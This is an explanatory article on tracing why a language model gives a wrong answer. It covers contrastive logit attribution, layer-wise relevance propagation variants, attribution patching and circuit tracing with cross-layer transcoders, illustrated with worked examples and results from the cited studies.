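# Explaining why a language model fails with circuit tracing and attribution methods

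## What counts as an explanation of a language model's failure?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants and coding agents run such a model repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. Sometimes the model fails, for example by naming the wrong city, ignoring an instruction, or writing a program that does not run. Developers want to know why a failure happened, partly so they can fix it and guess where else it will occur.

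Researchers can look for an explanation of a language model's wrong answer in two ways. They can measure the computation inside the network and trace the wrong word back to the words of the prompt and the internal steps that produced it. Or they can give the prompt and the answer to a language model and ask it to write down what went wrong. Both methods produce something that reads like an explanation. To judge whether it is one, we need some understanding of how the network produces a word and a standard for explanations beyond sounding right.

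### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. From then on, each token position has one running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 blocks of layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

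Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

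Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the next token depends on the vector there. After the final block, the network multiplies that vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

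All this adding has a useful consequence, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) spell out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The final vector is a sum, so the logit of any token $t$ is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(t) = \Big(\mathbf{x} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{a} + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} \mathbf{m}\Big)\cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the starting vector of the last token, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ are what each attention head and each MLP layer added at that position, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. Every head and every MLP layer therefore has its own share of the score. Real models rescale the vector before the last multiplication, so the split is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant. Each share is also only a *direct* contribution. If an MLP layer near the end adds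 most of the score for the wrong word, it does so in response to what earlier layers put into the stream, and the sum doesn't show that influence. Tracing the earlier steps requires rules for passing a score backwards through the layers, or transcoders, which are more readable substitutes that researchers train to imitate the MLP layers.

A single logit means little on its own, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A gap of 1 between two tokens makes the first about 2.7 times as probable as the second, whatever the other scores are. So in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask why the wrong token (the target token) scored higher than a correct alternative (the contrast token).

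A neuron is one of the numbers in an MLP layer just after the non-linear function. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the incoming vector, and the more active it is, the more of its own fixed output vector the layer adds to the stream. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated kinds of content. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with an ideal image classifier, in which each neuron stands for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Because language model neurons are often mixed in this way, researchers train a separate dictionary that breaks the network's activity down into features, units that are each active for one recognisable kind of content. Some authors use "feature" more loosely, for any recognisable property of the input that the network represents.

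### What went wrong, where, and why

The question "why did the model fail?" often combines three questions. The first is what went wrong, which one can usually answer by comparing the output with the correct one. The second is where in the output it first went wrong. A model that solves a long algebra problem may drop a minus sign in the third line and then reason correctly from there to a wrong result. Tracing the final number back would lead to the line above it, which is accurate but doesn't explain the error. Tan and colleagues therefore define the target token as the first one at which the model leaves a correct path. The third question is what in the model caused the departure, and it is the hardest to answer.

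*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) uses medical terms for a similar division. A symptom is a bad output that anyone can observe. A sign is evidence that usually takes an instrument or expert knowledge to reveal. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of symptoms and signs, and is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

An explanation should go beyond symptoms because the same symptom can have different causes. Tan and colleagues list three internal causes that can lead to similar behaviour: the model gives relevant words too little weight, it gives irrelevant words too much, or its internal representations contain a bias. In an invented example, a user writes: "Our Sydney office needs this for a form. Give the capital of the country below, not its best-known city. Country: Australia. City:" The model continues with "Sydney", but the right answer is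 Canberra.

Perhaps the instruction got too little weight, and the model simply produced the best-known city. Perhaps the mention of the Sydney office pulled the answer towards Sydney. Or perhaps the model learned in training that Sydney *is* the capital. The output is identical in all three cases, but the causes lead to different expectations about edited prompts:

| Edit to the prompt | Instruction has too little weight | "Sydney office" has too much weight | Model has stored a false fact |
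|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney office" becomes "Perth office" | Still Sydney | Canberra, or possibly Perth | Still Sydney |
| "Australia" becomes "Turkey" | Istanbul | Ankara | Ankara |
| Only "What is the capital of Australia?" remains | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |

No two columns match, so three easy edits would distinguish the causes. Rewording the prompt could fix the first two causes, but the third would require changing the model or giving it a reference source to search.

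Real cases can be more complicated than the table. For example, a model's weak memory of Australia's capital and a stray mention of Sydney might produce the wrong answer only in combination. Fixing either one would then restore "Canberra", and an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete but not false.

### Correlation and intervention

Suppose someone now looks inside the network and finds that a feature for Sydney is strongly active when the model fails. This doesn't show that the feature caused the failure. The prompt contains the word "Sydney", so the feature would probably be active for Turkey and Japan as well, where the model may answer correctly. Even a feature that is active in most failing runs and in few successful ones might not cause the failures. For example, prompts that mention an office might also be longer, and the length might be what weakens the instruction.

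An intervention avoids this problem by changing one thing and observing the output. A researcher can switch the Sydney feature off (ablation) or scale it up or down (steering) and see whether the gap between the logits of "Sydney" and "Canberra" changes. If it doesn't, either the feature's activity was not what kept "Sydney" ahead, or something else in the network compensated. Editing the prompt is also an intervention, but on the input rather than the network's internals.

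The distinction is easy to overlook because so much internal evidence looks causal. Beekman notes that a high attention weight on a word need not mean that the word mattered for the output, even though the weights seem to show what the model "looked at". *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, found a similar gap in tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the suspected part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how one led to the other, so readers had to supply the causal link themselves.

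### Standards for an explanation

The oldest distinction in this literature is between plausibility and faithfulness. In the wording of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The same paper warns that an explanation with plausibility alone may be the worst case where something important hangs on it, since nobody has a reason to doubt it. (The word has a second life in research on hallucination, where a "faithful" output is one that sticks to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) complains that people confuse the two senses.)

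There is no record of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation against. As Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different things. Three of these proxies matter most for explaining failures.

Two come as a pair. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of highlighted input words, ask what happens to the probability $p$ of the model's original output when one deletes the highlighted words, and when one deletes everything else:

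$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{input without the highlighted words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{highlighted words alone})$$

An explanation is sufficient if the parts it names reproduce the output by themselves, and comprehensive if removing them destroys it. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70, and an explanation highlights "Sydney office", "Australia" and "City:". Without those words the probability falls to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.65, which is good because higher is better. With only those words the probability is 0.66, so sufficiency is 0.04, which is also good because lower is better for this score. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) flips the sufficiency score so that higher is better on both. Both ideas also apply inside the network, where one keeps or ablates internal units instead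 of words.

An explanation can be sufficient without being comprehensive. If the prompt mentioned the Sydney office twice, an explanation that highlighted only the first mention might be sufficient but not comprehensive, because the second mention would have the same effect on the model. Deleting words also creates odd inputs. "Sydney office Australia City:" is barely a request, and the model's response to it may reflect the oddness as much as the importance of the missing words. Sun counts this among the main limits of such tests. The scores can also be gamed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), an added procedure raised comprehensiveness on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's performance on the task stayed the same.

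The third test, counterfactual prediction, is whether the explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example from the paper, GPT-4 judged it hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and correct about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

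Chen and colleagues score explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed inputs on which the reader's prediction matches the model's actual output, counting only inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those inputs, so an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question scores low. Faithfulness alone is not enough on these measures, because a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful but a human reader could not use it to predict the model's output.

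For failures, this is probably the most useful of the three tests, since a developer would apply it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a coding mistake by Gemma, a Google model. The proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused the mistake, so renaming the parameters should remove it. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they sampled 30 responses and measured how often the mistake occurred.

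Counterfactual prediction has limits too. When outputs are long, a reader can predict at most their content. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader may know a news summary will mention the opening ceremony without knowing the exact words. A reader may also predict well without an explanation, from general knowledge of how such models behave. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests people and language-model judges in two phases, without the explanation and then with it, so that only the improvement is credited to the explanation.

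### Internal traces and text-only explanations

An internal trace starts from a score, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra", and divides it among the words of the prompt or the units inside the network. This requires access to the model's weights and a fair amount of computation. The argument for a trace's faithfulness is that its numbers come from the calculation that produced the failure, although every practical method simplifies that calculation somewhere. The result is a heatmap or a graph that a person or a second language model must interpret, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the numbers are right.

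A text-only explanation is a plain-language account that a language model writes after reading the prompt and the output, perhaps with other examples of the same behaviour. It requires no access to the weights, so it works on any model one can query. The writer may be a different model or the one that failed. Even when the failed model explains its own answer, the computation that produces the explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings may worsen this problem by favouring explanations that people find convincing.

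One way to test whether a model's written explanation is faithful is to insert a word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Sun reports the objection that this test measures only whether the model is self-consistent, without examining its internal computation.

Even so, a text-only explanation may well be correct. Anyone who has read the Sydney prompt can guess that the mention of the office caused the failure. If that guess is right, an internal trace that highlights "Sydney office" adds little beyond some confirmation. To measure how much a trace adds in general, researchers have to compare readers who have it with readers who have only the transcript, asking both to predict the model's output on the same edited prompts.

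## How is a wrong word traced back to the words of the prompt?

In the Sydney example, tracing the logit of "Sydney" alone would explain why it is high, but not why it is higher than the logit of "Canberra". Contrastive attribution therefore gives each word of the prompt a share of the difference between the two logits.

If $\mathbf{h}$ is the final vector at the last position and $\mathbf{u}$ a token's column of the unembedding matrix, the difference is

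$$\Delta\ell = \text{logit}(\text{target}) - \text{logit}(\text{contrast}) = \mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{target}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{contrast}})$$

Anything that raises the logits of "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally cancels out of the difference between them. The Sydney prompt ends with "City:", so much of the network's computation probably makes city names more likely in general. Suppose an MLP layer adds 3.0 to the logit of "Sydney" and 2.9 to the logit of "Canberra". The layer would look important in a trace of "Sydney" alone, but it contributes only 0.1 to the difference.

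The subtraction can also remove the cause of the failure. If the model should have asked the user a question, the cause would be the push towards naming any city, and comparing "Sydney" with "Canberra" would cancel it out. So the choice of contrast token matters. Tan and colleagues choose the highest-ranked alternative that returns the model to a correct path when it replaces the wrong token. They also tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that pushed hardest for the wrong answer stayed the same.

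They trace only differences above 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1). Smaller differences are hard to trust, because running the same model at lower numerical precision can shift them by up to 0.5.

### Gradient times input

The simplest way to divide a score among its inputs uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives its relevance. Take the score $f = 3a - 2b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that $f = -1$. The gradients are 3 and −2, so the relevances are 3 and −4, which add up to −1. Here, each relevance equals the amount the score would fall if that input were set to zero, so the −4 means that setting $b$ to zero would raise the score by 4.

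In a language model, the inputs are the starting vectors of the tokens. The relevance of token $i$ is a sum over the numbers $x_{i,k}$ in its vector:

$$R_i = \sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

Software for training neural networks computes all these gradients in one backward pass, from the output to the inputs. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give the relevance of every word in the prompt.

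The relevances add up to $f$ in the small example because $f$ is linear. A transformer is not linear, and gradient times input gives incorrect relevances in several of its parts. For example, SiLU, the activation function in many MLP layers, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of 1, its output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so gradient times input assigns a relevance of 0.93 to an output of 0.73.

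Products cause a different problem because the gradient counts them twice. When a network computes 2 × 3 = 6, each factor gets a relevance of 6, for a total of 12. Attention heads contain such products because they multiply weights by vectors, and both depend on the prompt. Many MLP layers also contain them, in gates where one computed value multiplies another.

Gradient times input fails worst at normalisation, the rescaling of a vector before each layer. The sum of gradient times input over a vector is the rate at which the score changes as that vector is scaled up. Normalisation undoes this scaling, so the rate is close to zero and almost all the relevance disappears. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the surviving share is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{variance})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They also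 proved that attention heads generally don't preserve the total relevance, so an explanation can give some heads too much weight and others too little.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a set of rules for passing a score, called relevance, backwards through a network one layer at a time. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers from image classifiers, where it was invented to measure how much each pixel contributed to the output. Here the relevance at the output is $\Delta\ell$. In a linear layer, each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 4 and its value of 2 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −1, the inputs receive 6 and −2, which still add up to 4.

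In general, if $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributed to unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} \pm \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. The small number $\varepsilon$, which has the same sign as the sum, limits their size. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so only the non-linear parts need new rules.

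Ali and colleagues proposed rules for attention and normalisation that later papers call CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which combines these rules with others for the remaining parts of the model. The method in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) differs mainly in how it handles attention.

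| Part of the network | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes to the vectors that the head averages | Send half the relevance to those vectors and half to the attention weights, then back through the softmax that produced the weights |
| Activation function | Treat the factor between 0 and 1 as a constant, so relevance passes through unchanged | Same |
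| Normalisation | Treat the scaling factor as a constant | Same |
| Gate | Send half the relevance to each of the two values | Same |

If the attention weights are treated as constants, a trace shows what information a head moved to the last position, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from. For example, if "City:" made a head attend to "Sydney", "City:" gets no relevance for that effect. AttnLRP can give "City:" some relevance because it also traces the attention weights back to the words that determined them.

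Neither method requires anyone to program these rules layer by layer. Training software lets a programmer mark a number as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. For an activation function, one marks the factor. An input of 1 still gives 0.73, but the slope is now 0.73 as well, so gradient times input gives the right amount. For a product $ab$, one writes

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

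The value is the same, but only the first half has a gradient. For 2 × 3 = 6, each factor now receives 3 instead of 6. Such changes affect only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same, while ordinary gradient times input now follows the LRP rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved this for both LRP and AttnLRP. Its version of AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier one that programmed the rules explicitly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who describe attribution graphs automatically with their system *ADAG*, call a model with this kind of backward pass a replacement model, because for one prompt it behaves like a linear model whose contributions can be added up.

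To see whether the rules help, Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 examples in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They traced the difference between the two logits back to the words and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 88% | 71% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% |
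| Gradient times input | 37% | 26% |
| Random scores | 24% | 28% |

Gradient times input is hardly better than chance on one model and no better on the other. The LRP variants do far better, but neither is best on both models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Their test is also limited as a guide to explaining failures, because they scored only examples where the model chose the right verb form. In those examples the model presumably relied on the subject, but when a model fails, there is no such obvious word to check an attribution against.

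### Which variants conserve relevance

A method conserves relevance if the relevances of the inputs add up to the score. Unlike gradient times input, the rules of CP-LRP and RelP conserve relevance, except for the part that goes to biases (constants that a layer adds regardless of its input) and to the stabiliser $\varepsilon$. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes this exception for LRP in general.

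AttnLRP does not conserve total relevance, because its rule for the softmax inside attention is gradient times input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax formula it gives multiplies by the attention scores, so when all the scores are zero, the softmax passes on no relevance, however much it receives. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that the softmax is like a bias, in that it produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of the relevance belongs to no input.

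Even when a method conserves relevance, a heatmap of the prompt may leave out part of the total. The token that marks the start of the text often receives very large relevance, because attention heads tend to put weight on it regardless of content. Tan and colleagues grey out this and other special tokens, and scale the colours to the largest relevance among the rest. The colours therefore show each word's relevance relative to the other words, rather than its share of $\Delta\ell$.

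### Why deleting a word may not remove its relevance

Suppose that $\Delta\ell$ in the Sydney example is 2.0, which means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "Sydney", and that three words in the prompt account for all of it. Positive relevance favours the wrong answer, and negative relevance favours "Canberra". The word "Sydney" has a relevance of +1.5, "Australia" has +1.0 and "capital" has −0.5. So "capital" favoured the right answer, but too weakly to outweigh the other two words.

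It is tempting to conclude that deleting "Sydney" from the prompt would reduce the difference from 2.0 to 0.5, and that the model would still give the wrong answer. Whether this is true depends on how the words combine. Let $s$, $a$ and $c$ be 1 if "Sydney", "Australia" and "capital" are in the prompt and 0 if they are not, and suppose that

$$\Delta\ell = 0.5s + 2.0sa - 0.5c$$

The middle term is an interaction. Mentioning a Sydney office makes the model favour Sydney as the answer mainly when the country is Australia. A method that splits this term equally gives "Sydney" and "Australia" 1.0 each, which produces the relevances above. But deleting "Sydney" removes the whole interaction as well as the 0.5, so the difference falls by 2.5, to −0.5, and the model answers "Canberra".

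The interaction might take place in an attention head, with "Australia" raising the weight that the head puts on "Sydney". A method that treats attention weights as constants would then assign the whole interaction to "Sydney":

| Word | Relevance if the interaction is split equally | Relevance if attention weights are constants | Fall in $\Delta\ell$ if the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
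| "Australia" | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "capital" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Both sets of relevances add up to 2.0, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. No set that adds up to 2.0 can match the effects of all three deletions, because together those effects include the interaction twice. In the column with constant weights, "Australia" has no relevance, although deleting it would give the two answers equal scores.

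You et al. give an example with three factors, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the result by 24. Suppose a method splits the relevance of each product equally between the two numbers multiplied. If the network multiplies the first two factors first, the three factors receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, so part of the explanation comes from the order of the arithmetic.

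You et al. used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews. They deleted input words one at a time and compared the effects with the words' relevance scores. CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, matched the deletions better than AttnLRP did. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early layers.

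Tan and colleagues ran a less demanding test on 60 failures. They masked tokens from most to least relevant until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method, which failed altogether in a few cases. The choice between the two LRP variants therefore makes little difference when looking for a word worth editing. Neither variant can replace making the edit and running the model to find out how much the output changes.

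### From a heatmap to a graph

A heatmap shows how much relevance each word received, but not the route its influence took through the model. "Sydney" may have influenced the last position directly, or an early layer may first have copied information about it to "office". To distinguish these routes, Tan and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are hidden states. A hidden state is the running vector at one token position after a given layer.

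The backward pass that produces the heatmap also gives the relevance of every hidden state along the way. It does not reveal how much of one state's relevance came from each state in an earlier layer, so finding that out takes further backward passes. Let $\mathbf{h}_t^{(j)}$ be the state at position $j$ in the later layer, and let $\mathbf{g}_t^{(j)}$ be its gradient from the first pass, which now counts as a constant. Their product $\mathbf{h}_t^{(j)}\cdot\mathbf{g}_t^{(j)}$ is a single number, the relevance of that state. Tracing this number back to position $i$ in the earlier layer $s$ gives the weight of the edge between the two:

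$$A_{j,i} = \sum_k h_{s}^{(i,k)}\,\frac{\partial\big(\mathbf{h}_t^{(j)}\cdot\mathbf{g}_t^{(j)}\big)}{\partial h_{s}^{(i,k)}}$$

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, this would take $n$ backward passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues reduce the number with a method from earlier work on graphs of features. They put $B$ identical copies of the earlier layer's states into one batch, which a graphics processor can handle all at once, and start the backward pass from a different one of the later layer's states in each copy. This reduces the number of passes from $n$ to $n/B$, rounded up. With 1,508 tokens and batches of 8, that is 189 passes instead of 1,508.

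The saving in time is smaller because each pass now does more work. For a prompt of that length on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, batches of 8 cut the time from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds but increased peak memory about sevenfold. Batches of 16 were slower than batches of 8. The speedup was larger for shorter prompts. At 252 tokens, batches of 8 cut the time from 1.26 to 0.14 seconds.

Nearly every state passes some relevance to every later one, so the full graph is unreadable. Tan and colleagues drop nodes with a relevance between −0.01 and 0.01. For each pair of layers, they then keep only the strongest edges that together carry 85% of the total absolute relevance. Finally, they discard every node without a path to the last position in the final layer, where the model chose the wrong token.

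The result is coarse because each node adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a vector. If some of those numbers together contribute +5 to the wrong answer and the others −5, the node has a relevance of zero and disappears from the graph, even though both groups affected the answer. A graph of neurons or features can separate the two, but it has many more nodes.

### Why not simply intervene?

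Activation patching measures causes inside the network directly. A researcher runs the model on two closely matched prompts, copies the output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run into the other, and observes how the logits change. In a common test, the original prompt might be "After Paul and Anna went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", where the correct next word is "Anna". The second prompt swaps the two names and changes nothing else, so the correct next word is "Paul". If copying one head's output from the second run into the first shifts the prediction towards "Paul", that head carries information about who should receive the ball. Many papers call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted".

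This takes a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching approximates all the results at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\mathbf{n}_{\text{second prompt}} - \mathbf{n}_{\text{original}})\cdot\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial \mathbf{n}}$$

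Here $\mathbf{n}$ is the component's output. The original RelP does the same calculation but replaces the ordinary gradient with the LRP rules. Arora and colleagues instead multiply the result of those rules by a neuron's own activity, so they need only one prompt.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about giving an object to someone. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. This is good evidence that the changed backward pass can track real causes. It also fits You and colleagues' finding about deleted words, since RelP and CP-LRP both treat attention weights as constants. But the prompts were short, came from fixed templates, and each had a matching partner.

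Real failures rarely come with such a second prompt, which Tan and colleagues give as a reason for choosing another method. In the Sydney prompt, replacing "Sydney office" with "Perth office" gives a usable second prompt, but only someone who already suspects those words would know to make that change. If the real problem is that the instruction had too little weight, it isn't clear what the second prompt should be. Making the instruction more forceful would add tokens and shift the positions of everything after it, so the two runs would no longer line up. In Tan and colleagues' study, the prompts for failures involving agents average more than 12,000 tokens, and almost anything in them might be the cause.

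Contrastive attribution needs only one prompt because it compares two possible outputs, here "Sydney" and "Canberra". A developer needs to know that "Canberra" is correct, but doesn't have to guess in advance which part of the prompt led the model to "Sydney".

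## How does circuit tracing map the steps between the prompt and the wrong word?

A graph of hidden states shows which positions and layers the wrong word depended on, but not what each of them contributed. The vector at the word "Dallas" may encode a city, a state, a football team and grammatical information, all within a single node of the graph. Circuit tracing splits such nodes into smaller units, each ideally representing one recognisable kind of content. Researchers can then follow the steps from prompt to output and look for the one that went wrong.

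The usual example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that continues with "Austin" may have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. We can't tell which from the answer alone. "Austin" is correct, but if we know the steps that led to it, we know where a wrong answer could arise.

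*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method step by step. Researchers at Anthropic developed it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

### Choosing the units

Ameisen and colleagues use features as nodes instead of neurons, because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated kinds of content. The features are the units of a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input while keeping most of its units inactive.

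Their version is a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of the features there and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

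JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features. In the research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%. This step reduces the computation at each token to a short list of features that a person can inspect, but it discards whatever the transcoder failed to learn.

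Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter. Many layers of a language model mostly amplify what an earlier layer wrote, and transcoders trained separately on each layer use a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In this example, the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

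### Making the model linear for one prompt

The next step is to run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. Small errors compound from layer to layer, and the largest transcoder for the research model reproduced the model's top-ranked token on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. This modified model is of little use for explaining a particular failure, since it may not fail in the same way.

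For the one prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the stand-in. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstructed one. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors, copying both from the original model's run and treating them as constants. They call the result a local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

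The match would be exact even for a transcoder with random weights, because larger corrections would make up the difference, so it is not evidence that the features are right. The step gives a well-defined measure of how much each unit contributed to each later unit on this prompt. It leaves out why the attention weights have the values they do, and it doesn't directly measure contributions on other prompts.

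Each correction becomes a reconstruction-error node in the graph. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one of them stops there and leaves the error unexplained. On one test prompt, paths that reached back to the words of the prompt carried 61% of the influence on the output, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders.

The share can be far worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. This especially matters when explaining failures, because the transcoder's reconstruction is more likely to be poor on prompts that confuse the model.

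### From contributions to a readable graph

The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the activity of the source times the strength of the connection:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with frozen weights. Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for Texas, so it contributes 2.0. If a feature for the word "state" contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes 0.4, the input to the Texas feature is exactly 3.0, and two-thirds of it comes from Dallas. One backward pass from a feature gives all the edges that lead into it.

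Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to decide which ones matter for the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, its entries are the one-step influences between nodes, those of $N^2$ are the influences over two steps, and so on. The total is

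$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented example, if the Texas feature supplies 30% of the input to the logit of "Austin", the Dallas feature has an influence of 0.2 on "Austin" through the Texas feature. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. It also discards many weak contributions, which could still matter in combination. The ranking ignores signs, so a node that worked against the output ranks as high as one that worked equally strongly for it.

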